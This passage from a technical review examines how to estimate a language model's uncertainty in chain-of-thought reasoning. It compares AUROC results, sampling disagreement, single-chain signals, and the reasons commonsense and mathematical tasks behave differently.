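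The pooled figure is the right one for deciding which questions to abstain on. In the original example, a threshold of 0.5 keeps the easy question and drops the hard one, which raises the accuracy of single answers from 50% to 90%. For this purpose, the test should include only the answer the system would give to each question, and the mix of questions should resemble what the system will face in use. If school arithmetic is pooled with olympiad problems, a score that only separates the two kinds of problem can get a high AUROC. Del and colleagues avoided this by computing AUROC separately for each task before averaging. The prefix-consistency figures are within-problem, so they aren't comparable with pooled ones.

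### Few errors and unstable runs

AUROC is the average, across wrong answers, of the share of right answers that score higher. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, the precision of this average depends mostly on the number of wrong answers. If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.07 with 12 wrong answers and 0.025 with 100. A model that solves 98% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems makes about 26 errors, which gives a standard error of 0.05, too large to distinguish an AUROC of 0.75 from one of 0.80. This is one reason for the wide intervals in the study by Arana and colleagues.

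Sampling more chains per question produces more wrong answers, but many of them repeat the same mistake on the same few problems. The errors that remain on a nearly solved benchmark may also be unusual, because they are more likely to come from a consistent error or a disputed answer label, and repeated runs will agree in either case. A low AUROC on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that agreement would fail as an uncertainty estimate on harder questions.

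Results can also change from run to run. Potamitis, Klein and Arora (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, repeated every combination of model, reasoning method and task ten times. Their tasks covered mathematics, coding, question answering, science and sonnet writing. Four reasoning models that worked without extra scaffolding had these average scores, with confidence intervals:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
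| DeepSeek R1 | 48.7 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5 ± 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2 ± 12.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.7 ± 4.5 |

The highest and lowest averages differ by only three points, so these results don't establish which model is best. Qwen3-235B is the least predictable, although its wide interval may reflect differences between tasks as well as between runs.

A second experiment tested a small GPT-4.1 model with different reasoning methods. Plain step-by-step prompting scored 8.0 ± 1.6. When Potamitis and colleagues clarified the prompt and made the answer parser more tolerant of formatting, the score rose to 39.8 ± 1.4. Across ten methods, the gains ranged from 8 to 32 points, but the intervals narrowed by less than one point.

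The original intervals were narrow even though the scores were far too low. Ten repetitions can measure random variation, but they can't reveal a parser that misreads the same format every time. In an uncertainty study, this kind of fault would corrupt both the answers being compared and the labels marking which are correct. *ReasonBENCH* measures the spread of task scores, not of AUROCs, so it gives no direct margin of error for the experiments in earlier sections. Its results are still a good reason not to rely on a difference of one or two points from a single set of runs.

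### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Almost all the validation tests label a chain by its final answer. In the earlier problem, Tom has 12 apples, gives away a third and buys 5 more. A model might subtract 3 instead of 4, then add 4 instead of 5, and still reach the correct total of 13. These tests would label the chain correct, so a score that marked it as doubtful would get a lower AUROC, even though both steps are wrong.

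Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose scoring the chain itself. They treat the validity of the chain and the correctness of the answer as separate questions, and call a right answer from an invalid chain a silent reasoning failure. Their score combines four quantities between 0 and 1:

- how likely each step is to be valid, according to a verifier;
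- how well the chain supports the answer, including whether changing an important step changes the answer in the expected direction;
- how strongly repeated runs agree on an answer;
- how similar the chains that reach the majority answer are.

With weights $w_m$ that add up to 1, and leaving out a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, the score is

$$\mathrm{RAFS} = 100 \prod_m s_m^{w_m}.$$

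When the weights are equal, with three quantities at 0.9 and the verifier's rating of the steps at 0.1, the score is 52, while an ordinary average would give 70. Multiplying the quantities keeps strong agreement from hiding a bad step. The method also returns the earliest step that looks suspect.

Shukla and colleagues present a preregistered plan for testing the score on GSM8K and MATH, so its performance is not yet known. The test of changed steps could underrate a sound chain. In this test, a separate model reads the altered chain and gives an answer. A capable model may repair the alteration, as the reasoning models tested by von Recum and colleagues usually did, and the original chain would then get less credit for supporting its answer.

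*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a related method. In the first stage, a small trained network estimates confidence from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model then judges whether each step has support, follows from earlier steps and helps reach the conclusion, and a second stage uses these judgments to adjust the confidence. After training on HotpotQA, the first stage had an AUROC of 0.759 on that dataset, 0.751 on the commonsense benchmark StrategyQA and 0.625 on MuSiQue.

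The step judgments improved calibration less reliably. On HotpotQA, their calibration error was 0.011, compared with 0.020 for the best standard method, but on MuSiQue and StrategyQA a standard method was slightly better. These tests used answer correctness as the label, so they don't show whether *ChainUQ* finds invalid reasoning behind correct answers. And because the judge assessed both the steps and the final answer, any kind of error it tends to miss could affect both the score and the label.

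There is some evidence that confidence reflects the quality of reasoning. Taubenfeld and colleagues had two doctoral students review 90 MMLU-Pro responses without seeing the correct answers or the models' confidence. The students found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the relatively low-confidence responses and 33% of the relatively high-confidence ones. The low-confidence responses included equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so correctness alone is less likely to explain the difference.

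### Signals from a single chain

Ten runs take roughly ten times as much compute as one, so repeated sampling should be compared with signals that need only a single chain. *CoT-UQ* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) has the model pick out keywords from each reasoning step and rate their importance from 1 to 10. The confidence score is the average probability of the keywords, weighted by importance. If "12 apples" has probability 0.95 and importance 2, and "gives away 4" has probability 0.60 and importance 10, the score is 0.66, compared with 0.78 for an unweighted average.

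With Llama 3.1-8B on GSM8K, the method raised the AUROC of average token probability from 0.53 to 0.64. The best result on any of the five datasets was 0.70, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Zhang and Zhang report an average improvement of 5.9 points over other single-response signals. Some of that improvement came from scores that remained near chance, such as P(True) on GSM8K, which rose from 0.48 to 0.53. The method also needs extra prompts to extract and rate the keywords.

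Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, use the shape of uncertainty over the whole chain to predict whether the answer is right. At each token they compute three measures of uncertainty, including entropy, for both the next token and the eventual answer. They summarize each of the six curves by its early, middle and late averages, its slope and how closely it follows a straight line. A classifier trained on chains with known outcomes makes the prediction from these 30 numbers.

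The validation tests covered five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. The highest AUROC, 0.807, came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. On ProntoQA the same model scored 0.519, and Llama 3.1-8B did best, at 0.799. The first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K, so the method might allow a system to stop a bad reasoning chain early.

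Unlike counting answers, this approach needs labelled chains for training, and a classifier may not transfer between models. In Llama 3.1, the curves of correct chains were usually closer to a straight line than those of incorrect chains, while the reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. The profiles are also a poor guide to which step is wrong. In an example from Qwen3, the first visible error coincided with one of many peaks, and the largest peaks were at the start of the chain and at the "Final Answer" heading.

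Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, count the tokens on which two models strongly disagree. A second model, usually a smaller one from the same family, reads the finished chain and gives its own next-token probabilities $Q$ for comparison with the first model's probabilities $P$. The disagreement is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q).$$

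This is the epistemic term that TokUR computes, except that it uses two different models instead of noisy copies of one model. A token counts as divergent if the disagreement exceeds a threshold chosen for each model family. Confidence starts at 0.95, falls by 0.09 for each divergent token, and stays at 0.05 after the tenth.

Across eight open models and four mathematics benchmarks, the count had an average AUROC of 0.753, only slightly above the best standard token-probability score at 0.738. Combining the count with average token probability raised the AUROC to 0.808. The count improved calibration much more, with an error of 13.0 points compared with at least 32.7 for the standard scores.

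Li and colleagues computed that calibration figure on repeated subsamples, which evidently had a different proportion of right answers from the models' ordinary output. For Qwen2.5-7B, average token probability had a calibration error of 45.3 points on MATH-500, where 76.1% of the answers were right, and 44.4 points on AIME 2025, where 9.1% were. A score that is always overconfident can be off by at most 23.9 points when 76.1% of answers are right. Subsamples with about equal numbers of right and wrong answers would explain both figures. Changing the proportion of right answers barely affects AUROC, but calibration measured on such a mix won't carry over to a model that is right 90% or 10% of the time.

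The tests on DeepSeek-V3.2 show that a better-calibrated score isn't always more useful. On AIME 2024, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.855 and a calibration error of 40.8 points. For the same chains, the divergent-token count had an AUROC of 0.671 and a calibration error of 13.5 points. Stated confidence would be the better choice for abstention, because it ranks answers better and a system can set its threshold at any value.

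Published AUROCs are a poor basis for ranking these methods. Self-certainty, which measures how sharply the model favours some tokens over others, had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K in the TokUR experiments, but Grünefeld and colleagues report 0.49 for the same signal, model and benchmark. Differences in prompts, decoding, filtering or the part of the output that was scored could contribute to this gap, which is larger than most of the improvements claimed for new methods. Comparisons across different models or datasets are even less meaningful.

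Comparisons on the same answers are more useful, and they don't show that perturbation is generally better. Agreement among sampled answers detected wrong answers better than embedding noise and TokUR did, and R2C's perturbed runs did better than asking the model once whether its answer was true. But ten runs started from scratch did worse than asking that question once, and a single confidence rating stated by the model usually ranked answers better than agreement between two runs.

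*CoT-UQ*, the uncertainty profiles and the divergent-token count are mainly tested against other signals from a single response. To find out whether any of them can replace repeated sampling, researchers would need to compare each one with repeated sampling, and with a combination of the two, using the same model, questions and amount of computation.

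## Why commonsense and mathematical tasks behave differently

The claim that uncertainty estimates behave differently on commonsense and mathematical tasks can mean three things. On one kind of task, a model's answers to the same question may vary more, that variation may predict errors better, or changes to the reasoning may alter the answer more often.

The amount of disagreement among a model's answers does not determine how well that disagreement predicts errors. If a model splits 3–2 on every commonsense question, it disagrees a lot, but the split is the same every time and so can't help find the wrong answers. If the same model is right and unanimous on 90 of 100 mathematics problems and splits only on the ten it gets wrong, disagreement is rare but predicts errors perfectly.

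### Counting reasoning paths on three benchmarks

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure for commonsense and mathematical tasks. They took up to 1,000 questions each from GSM8K, StrategyQA and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems designed to prevent shortcuts. Open models answered each question once with greedy decoding and then 8 to 32 times at a temperature of 0.7.

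To count the different lines of reasoning, the researchers split each chain into steps and embedded each step. They averaged the step embeddings in each partial chain, and treated two partial chains as the same if the cosine similarity of their averages met a threshold of 0.85 to 0.90. Merging the matching partial chains gives a branching graph, in which each route from the question to a finished answer counts as one path.

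With 16 samples, most models followed a median of about four to six paths on GSM8K and SVAMP. Joshi and colleagues say variety was greater on StrategyQA but give no figure.

A model can take several reasoning paths to the same answer. On StrategyQA, the models often built a geographic, a historical and a practical argument for the same yes or no, which gives several paths and an answer entropy of zero. The number of paths counted also depends on the embeddings. A sentence encoder probably produces almost identical embeddings for two chains that differ only in one number, even if their answers differ, while chains that cite different facts get distinct embeddings. The method may therefore find more paths in verbal reasoning even when the answers are no less stable.

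The published accuracies average over all three benchmarks:

| Model | Greedy answer correct | At least one of 16 samples correct | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | 1.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 73% | 1.49 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64% | 72% | 1.37 |

The caption labels these values "simulated" without explanation, and they are not fully consistent. A rise from 67% to 82% would mean that sampling corrected about 45% of the errors from greedy decoding, but the same row of the published table lists 31%. Counting a question as solved if any sample is right is also a poor test for yes-or-no questions, because 16 random guesses would include the right answer to all but one StrategyQA question in 65,536, on average.

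Even taken at face value, the results show no consistent order among the tasks. The benefit of sampling was greatest on GSM8K for the DeepSeek model, on StrategyQA for Llama, and on the two arithmetic sets for Mixtral. Kumar and colleagues measured answer entropy on GSM8K and StrategyQA, and neither was consistently higher. Five differences between the tasks could explain these mixed results.

### Fewer options, more agreement by chance

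If a model guesses evenly among $m$ options, five guesses all agree with probability

$$m \times \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{m^4}.$$

The effect on error detection is larger than this formula suggests. The last column of the table assumes a model that always answers some questions correctly and guesses afresh in each run on the rest. The share it always answers correctly is set for each format so that its majority answer is right 80% of the time.

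| Answer format | Five guesses all agree | Average majority share of five guesses | AUROC of the majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 6.25% | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Five options | 0.16% | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | One time in a trillion | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Most of the drop in AUROC on two-option questions comes from lucky guesses. A quarter of the model's right answers on these questions are guesses, and their samples split the same way as those for wrong answers. Unanimous wrong guesses lower AUROC by only about two points. The two-option format alone could therefore make disagreement between samples look less useful on StrategyQA than on GSM8K.

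Real models don't guess evenly among the options. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options reduced majority-vote accuracy from 50% to 29%, which suggests that part of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. A model that favours one position can give unanimous answers far more often than the formula predicts.

Althoubi's own measurements show that the number of options explains only part of the agreement. For each problem, he calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

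$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. If four wrong runs answer 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six possible pairs match, so $C$ is 0.5.

The figures below average his results for Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. AMC is an easier mathematics contest than AIME. The last column is a further calculation that rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and complete agreement is 1. Chance agreement is one third on GPQA, where three of the four options are wrong, and one ninth on MMLU-Pro.

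| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (free-form) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| AMC (free-form) | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MATH-500 (free-form) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPQA (four options) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Wrong answers matched about as often with ten options as with four, although chance agreement is a third as high with ten. They also matched far more often on MATH-500 than on AIME, which has the same format. Correcting for chance narrows the gap between MATH-500 and the multiple-choice sets but does not close it. All three free-form sets are mathematical, so subject and format change together. None of the five benchmarks tests commonsense.

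Programs can extract the wrong number from a free-form answer, which can exaggerate disagreement in mathematics. Yes-or-no answers leave less room for extraction errors. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, compared simple extraction rules with a language model judge. Two rules, which took a number from an answer-like phrase or from the last line, caused 463 of the 483 mismatches, usually by picking up an intermediate quantity. Mismatches affected under 1% of runs, but the two rules had to handle 46% of outputs with reasoning on, compared with 26% with it off.

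One small study conflicts with the format explanation. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tested whether the entropy of a Qwen visual reasoning model's answer tokens predicted its errors on 300 questions. The AUROC was 0.67 for yes-or-no answers and 0.68 for numbers, but 0.47 for other free-form answers. However, the study measured token entropy within one greedy answer, not disagreement between runs, and each group had fewer than 100 usable answers.

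Researchers could isolate the effect of format by adding five answer options to GSM8K problems and removing the options from CommonsenseQA questions, while keeping the questions themselves the same. If the AUROC changed with the format, that would strongly support the explanation. Options can also give away the answer, so the comparison would need questions that are equally hard in both formats.

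### Questions with more than one defensible answer

*Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) gives an example of a problem with several reasonable but contradictory answers: whether a guest should bring a gift to a birthday party if the invitation doesn't mention gifts. In a benchmark, one of those answers has to be marked as correct, a choice that seldom arises in school arithmetic.

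A few disputed labels can sharply lower the measured performance of an uncertainty estimate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its answers are unanimous and correct on 80 and split on the other 20, where half of its majority answers are wrong. Unanimity then predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.94. If the benchmark used the other defensible answer as the label on eight of the unanimous questions, those eight answers would count as errors and the AUROC would fall to 0.72, even though the model's answers were the same.

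Ambiguity makes the uncertainty estimate misleading when the model consistently answers under one reading of a question and the label is based on another. When the model's runs instead split between two defensible answers, their disagreement rightly indicates that the majority answer may not match the label.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* using ChaosNLI, a dataset where 100 people answered each question. In its commonsense part, αNLI, people read two observations and chose the more plausible of two explanations linking them. In the SNLI and MNLI parts, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

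Chen and colleagues tested seven open reasoning models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They read off the probability that each model gave to every option, once before any reasoning and once after a full chain. They compared these probabilities with the human answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The averages over the seven models are:

| Dataset | Accuracy, before → after reasoning | Divergence from human answers, before → after |
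|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 81.9% → 87.7% | 0.102 → 0.087 |
| SNLI | 66.0% → 76.7% | 0.134 → 0.121 |
| MNLI | 64.5% → 64.9% | 0.085 → 0.078 |

Reasoning brought the models' probabilities closer to the human distribution in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. On MNLI this happened even though five of the seven models became less accurate. Measuring accuracy against a single label can therefore hide an improvement in how well a model represents a question people disagree on.

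The study measured only the probabilities that remain after one reasoning chain, so it doesn't show how often fresh runs disagree. After reasoning, all seven models scored between 86% and 89% on αNLI, a commonsense task that many people have labelled, so ambiguity can't account for most of the answers there.

*MuSeToM* (2026) provides a test of disputed labels, using stories about characters who receive new evidence through their senses. In some difficult cases, the final label is that the character's belief stays the same. Models wrongly predicted a change in 58.9% of such cases where annotators had initially disagreed about the label, and in 43.3% of those where annotators had been unanimous. The difference was 15.6 percentage points (confidence interval 10.7 to 20.6).

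The models were less accurate on disputed questions, but they also made errors very often on undisputed ones. This comparison only measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether repeated runs would have revealed the errors. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) cites several earlier studies which found that people's judgements about what one sentence implies about another vary substantially, so related benchmarks probably contain disputed questions too.

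An experiment to isolate ambiguity could collect 100 human answers for each CommonsenseQA question and compare the AUROC of answer disagreement on contested and uncontested questions of equal difficulty. Another could include an option for questions with no settled answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) introduces problems with the choices "yes", "no" and "undetermined", in which a conclusion can be acceptable in everyday reasoning, formally valid, both or neither. A model that consistently chose "undetermined" on an ambiguous question would have low answer entropy, while a model that lacked the knowledge to answer might still give varying answers.

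### Stored falsehoods and slips in calculation

A model that has learned the false fact that polar bears live in Antarctica will answer that a polar bear could hunt a wild penguin. If it recalls that false fact in 95% of its runs, five runs will all give the same wrong answer 77% of the time. Calculation slips are much less likely to produce the same wrong answer in every run. A model with a 10% chance of a slip in each of five steps reaches the right answer in 59% of runs. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over five numbers, five runs will all give the same wrong number only about once in 50,000 questions.

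If models mostly repeat the same commonsense errors but make varying mathematical errors, disagreement should detect mathematical errors more easily. There is good evidence that models repeat the same errors about facts. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For every wrong greedy answer, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and counted the error as consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

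Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, but consistent errors were about as common or more common. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes, so agreement between its runs is a weaker sign that its answer is right.

Tan and colleagues then measured how well four methods separated right answers from each kind of error. Across four models and both datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on consistent ones. The second result follows almost entirely from the definition of a consistent error. If all the samples agree, their entropy is zero, and a right answer can't have lower entropy than that. The results for P(True) are more informative because the definition doesn't determine them. Its AUROC fell from 0.67–0.85 on inconsistent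 errors to 0.53–0.75 on consistent ones.

A second model can help detect consistent errors, because different models seldom share them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. The researchers trained classifiers to detect errors from a model's hidden states, using one dataset for training and the other for testing. The AUROC on consistent errors rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when they added the hidden states of a second model that had read the answer.

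The low overlap also makes it less likely that most of these errors are popular misconceptions, since those would probably appear in both models' training data. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open and mention later training as another possibility. The evidence therefore doesn't show that every consistent error is a false belief. SciQ and TriviaQA also test specialist facts more than everyday plausibility.

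The other half of the explanation, that mathematical errors scatter across different answers, holds for only some errors. In Althoubi's experiments, wrong answers on AIME rarely matched when reasoning was off. On MATH-500 with reasoning on, two wrong answers matched half the time, far too often for independent mistakes. A misread condition can lead every chain to the same wrong number, and Qwen3-30B-A3B seems to have repeated its GSM8K mistakes this way in experiments by Del and colleagues.

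Reasoning may leave behind the errors that vary least under perturbation. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers on 117 MATH-500 problems, compared with 25 with reasoning on. If rechecking removes slips more easily than misreadings, the remaining errors will be more consistent. But that can't be the whole cause, because the effect remained on problems that the model got wrong in both modes.

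Researchers could test this explanation by writing the relevant facts into StrategyQA questions and giving the model a calculator for GSM8K. The explanation would hold if the facts removed mostly unanimous errors and the calculator removed mostly scattered ones. Any unanimous errors that remained in mathematics would then probably come from misreading the question or using the wrong method.

### Whether the answer needs the chain

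A model usually can't multiply several numbers correctly without writing out intermediate results, but it may be able to judge whether an everyday event is plausible without them. When the answer doesn't depend on the chain of reasoning, ten chains may agree because the same initial judgment determines the answer in each, and changing a step will have little effect on the answer.

Accuracy before and after reasoning partly fits this idea. The seven models that Chen and colleagues tested averaged 82% on αNLI before writing anything. In Podolak and Verma's earlier experiment, 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy on factual questions but greatly improved it on mathematics.

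Older work shows that the label "commonsense" doesn't determine how a task behaves. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (2024), Wang and Zhou gave PaLM-2 Large questions without asking it to reason. They started a separate response with each of its ten most likely first tokens, continued each by greedy decoding, and averaged the probability gap between the top two candidates across the answer tokens.

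One GSM8K problem asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that price. Several continuations gave $60 directly, with gaps of 0.03 to 0.06, while one that worked through the calculation reached the correct answer, $64, with a gap of 0.99. A vote would have chosen $60 because the continuations that skipped the reasoning mostly gave the same wrong answer.

In their commonsense task, the model had to say whether celebrities were born in an even or odd year. For Nicolas Cage, the direct answers "Even" and "Odd" had gaps of 0.21 and 0.20, but "1964, an even year" had a gap of 0.95. Choosing the continuation with the most confident answer raised accuracy from 44% to 72% on the first 100 GSM8K questions, and from 57% to 95% on the birth years. The model needed a chain of thought for the birth-year question as much as for the mathematics, because it had to recall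 the year before it could classify it as even or odd.

New branches also helped at different points in the answer. In the arithmetic example, the model rarely recovered once it had started with a wrong number. On the birth-year task, changing a token in the middle of the answer could still lead the model to the year and then to the right conclusion.

Chen and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how changing the reasoning affects a commonsense answer. They gave each of the seven models the chains written by every other model. On αNLI, every model scored 89.0% with chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B and 87.2% with chains from gpt-oss-20b. Which model wrote the chain explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy.

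This shows that the chain can settle a commonsense answer, but the 99% needs some care. Accuracy ranged only from 85.8% to 89.2% over all 49 pairings, so the percentage describes small differences. The chains also usually end by stating a conclusion, which the next model may simply copy. Removing the later parts gives a better indication of what the reasoning contributes:

| Share of the chain supplied | αNLI: variation explained by the chain / by the model | MNLI: variation explained by the chain / by the model |
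|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% / 45% | 4% / 85% |
| 80% | 76% / 10% | 38% / 44% |
| 100% | 99% / 0.1% | 99.5% / 0.1% |

On αNLI, the chain had a substantial influence well before its end, while on MNLI most of its influence came in the last part. The chain had much less influence on how the models divided probability among the options. On αNLI, which model read the chain explained 77% of the variation in divergence from the human answers, and the chain itself explained only 15%.

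Commonsense answers can therefore change when the reasoning changes, even if the model could have answered without reasoning. But these were complete, sensible chains from other models, so they don't show how a model reacts to a false step. A more direct experiment would be to ask each question with and without reasoning, then group the questions in both domains by whether the chain changes the answer. If altering steps had similar effects on commonsense and mathematical questions within each group, the need for a chain would explain the difference better than the subject does.

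### Training on answers that a program can check

Del and colleagues note that developers apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mainly in mathematical domains. In this method, a program checks the model's answers and rewards the model for correct ones. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* adds that researchers also evaluate reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code, with little work on open-ended everyday inference.

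The training could affect disagreement in two opposite ways. If it teaches a model to check its work, fewer mistakes will remain, and hesitation may become a better sign of those that do. But rewarding only the final answer may also teach the model to follow one successful method, so that its runs agree even when the method fails. Althoubi cites work by Saha and colleagues in which this kind of training reduced the variety of continuations at points where a chain could branch.

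Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its reasoning version and found that disagreement fell much more on MATH than on MMLU-Pro or GPQA. This result seems to favour this explanation, but accuracy also rose most on MATH, which could account for the larger drop in disagreement there.

Althoubi's experiment also complicates the explanation that mathematical training makes wrong answers more alike. When the same weights produced a reasoning chain instead of answering directly, the match rate of wrong answers rose by 0.12 to 0.18 on the multiple-choice sets and by a median of about 0.13 on the mathematical sets. If mathematical training causes the rise, its effect isn't confined to mathematics. The experiment can't rule out this explanation because it didn't vary the training.

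Training may matter more than subject. Singal asked several models with 8 or 9 billion parameters the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, and tested whether answer entropy separated false from correct "yes" answers. The AUROC was 0.90 for a Qwen model that answers directly, 0.49 for its reasoning counterpart, and 0.72 for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, another reasoning model. On harder visual questions, the Qwen reasoning model's AUROC rose to 0.66.

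Singal attributes the contrast between the reasoning models to their training. The evidence is suggestive, but each of the three results rests on 34 to 51 false "yes" answers, and the Qwen reasoning model gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions. All answers came from greedy decoding, so sampling several reasoning chains per question might still reveal uncertainty that the answer tokens no longer show.

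Researchers could run a controlled test of whether training causes the difference, because a program can check multiple-choice commonsense answers too. They could train two copies of one model by the same method for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and one on commonsense questions. If each copy's disagreement became more informative only in the domain it had trained on, training would be the likely cause. If both improved mainly in mathematics, something else would have to explain the difference.

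### Matching difficulty and accuracy

The five explanations don't all push in the same direction. The table gives the most likely effect of each on commonsense tasks, compared with mathematical ones:

| Difference between the tasks | Amount of disagreement | Ability of disagreement to predict errors | Effect of altered reasoning on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer possible answers | Lower | Worse | Smaller |
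| Several defensible answers | Higher | Often worse | Larger |
| More stored falsehoods | Lower | Worse | Smaller |
| Less need for a chain | Lower | Uncertain | Smaller |
| Less relevant training | Higher | Uncertain | Larger |

The effects of ambiguity and stored falsehoods on average entropy could cancel out while both still make errors harder to detect. Two benchmarks with the same average entropy may therefore contain very different kinds of error.

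Unequal accuracy adds another problem. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer to a question and $h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, the answer entropy splits exactly into

$$H(A \mid x) = h(p) + (1-p)\,H(A \mid x, \text{wrong}).$$

The first term depends only on how often the model is right, and the last on how widely its wrong answers spread. At an accuracy of 70%, the first term is 0.61 nats. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the total is also 0.61 nats. If the wrong answers to a mathematics problem spread evenly over ten numbers, the total is 1.30 nats. Comparing average entropies mixes up these two terms unless the model is equally accurate on the questions being compared.

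Matching individual questions by their accuracy on the same samples used to compute entropy would cause a different problem, because on a yes-or-no question the accuracy $p$ completely determines the entropy. For example, 30% accuracy gives the same entropy as 70%. Difficulty should be measured independently, using another model's success rate or human results, as *KCSAT-ML* does for mathematics. Researchers can then choose sets of questions on which the tested model has similar overall accuracy.

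Althoubi's study shows how accuracy gains can mislead when some models have more room to improve than others. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote over eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models had only 3.6 to 5.2 points left to gain, while the others had 9.8 to 15.6, so both groups achieved about a quarter of the available improvement.

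The same problem affects any comparison between GSM8K and StrategyQA if the model makes many more errors on one than on the other, as GPT-4o did. A fair comparison would use the same model, free-form answers in both domains, and questions whose answers people agree on. It would also need around 100 wrong answers per domain for a reasonably precise AUROC.

### Where each kind of task seems fragile

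On commonsense questions, the model seems most likely to go wrong in its premise, either in the fact it recalls or in how it reads the question. A new chain can repeat the error because it starts from the same premise. The evidence for this is moderate for factual questions, where Tan and colleagues directly observed consistent errors, and weaker for questions about everyday plausibility. Mistral-7B's results on StrategyQA fit the pattern, with little disagreement and accuracy not far above chance, but they come from one older model. Embedding noise performs poorly on biographical facts, which also fits.

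In mathematics, more of the fragility is in the steps between the question and the answer. The evidence includes the jumps at single digits, the sensitivity of wrong steps to embedding noise, and the drop in small models' accuracy after a false sum was inserted. Repeated chains can expose such errors when different runs go wrong in different places. They work less well when every chain misreads the problem or follows the same wrong method, and Althoubi's results on MATH-500 suggest that these mistakes account for a good part of the errors that remain once a model reasons at length.

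Disagreement probably predicts errors better on free-form mathematics than on yes-or-no commonsense questions, but that judgement rests largely on the answer format and on evidence about trivia. The studies here don't establish that the difference remains when accuracy is matched. When the reasoning is altered, a task's difficulty is a better guide than its subject, because carried-forward errors varied widely within MMLU, and the two versions of MATCHA put GSM8K and StrategyQA in opposite orders.
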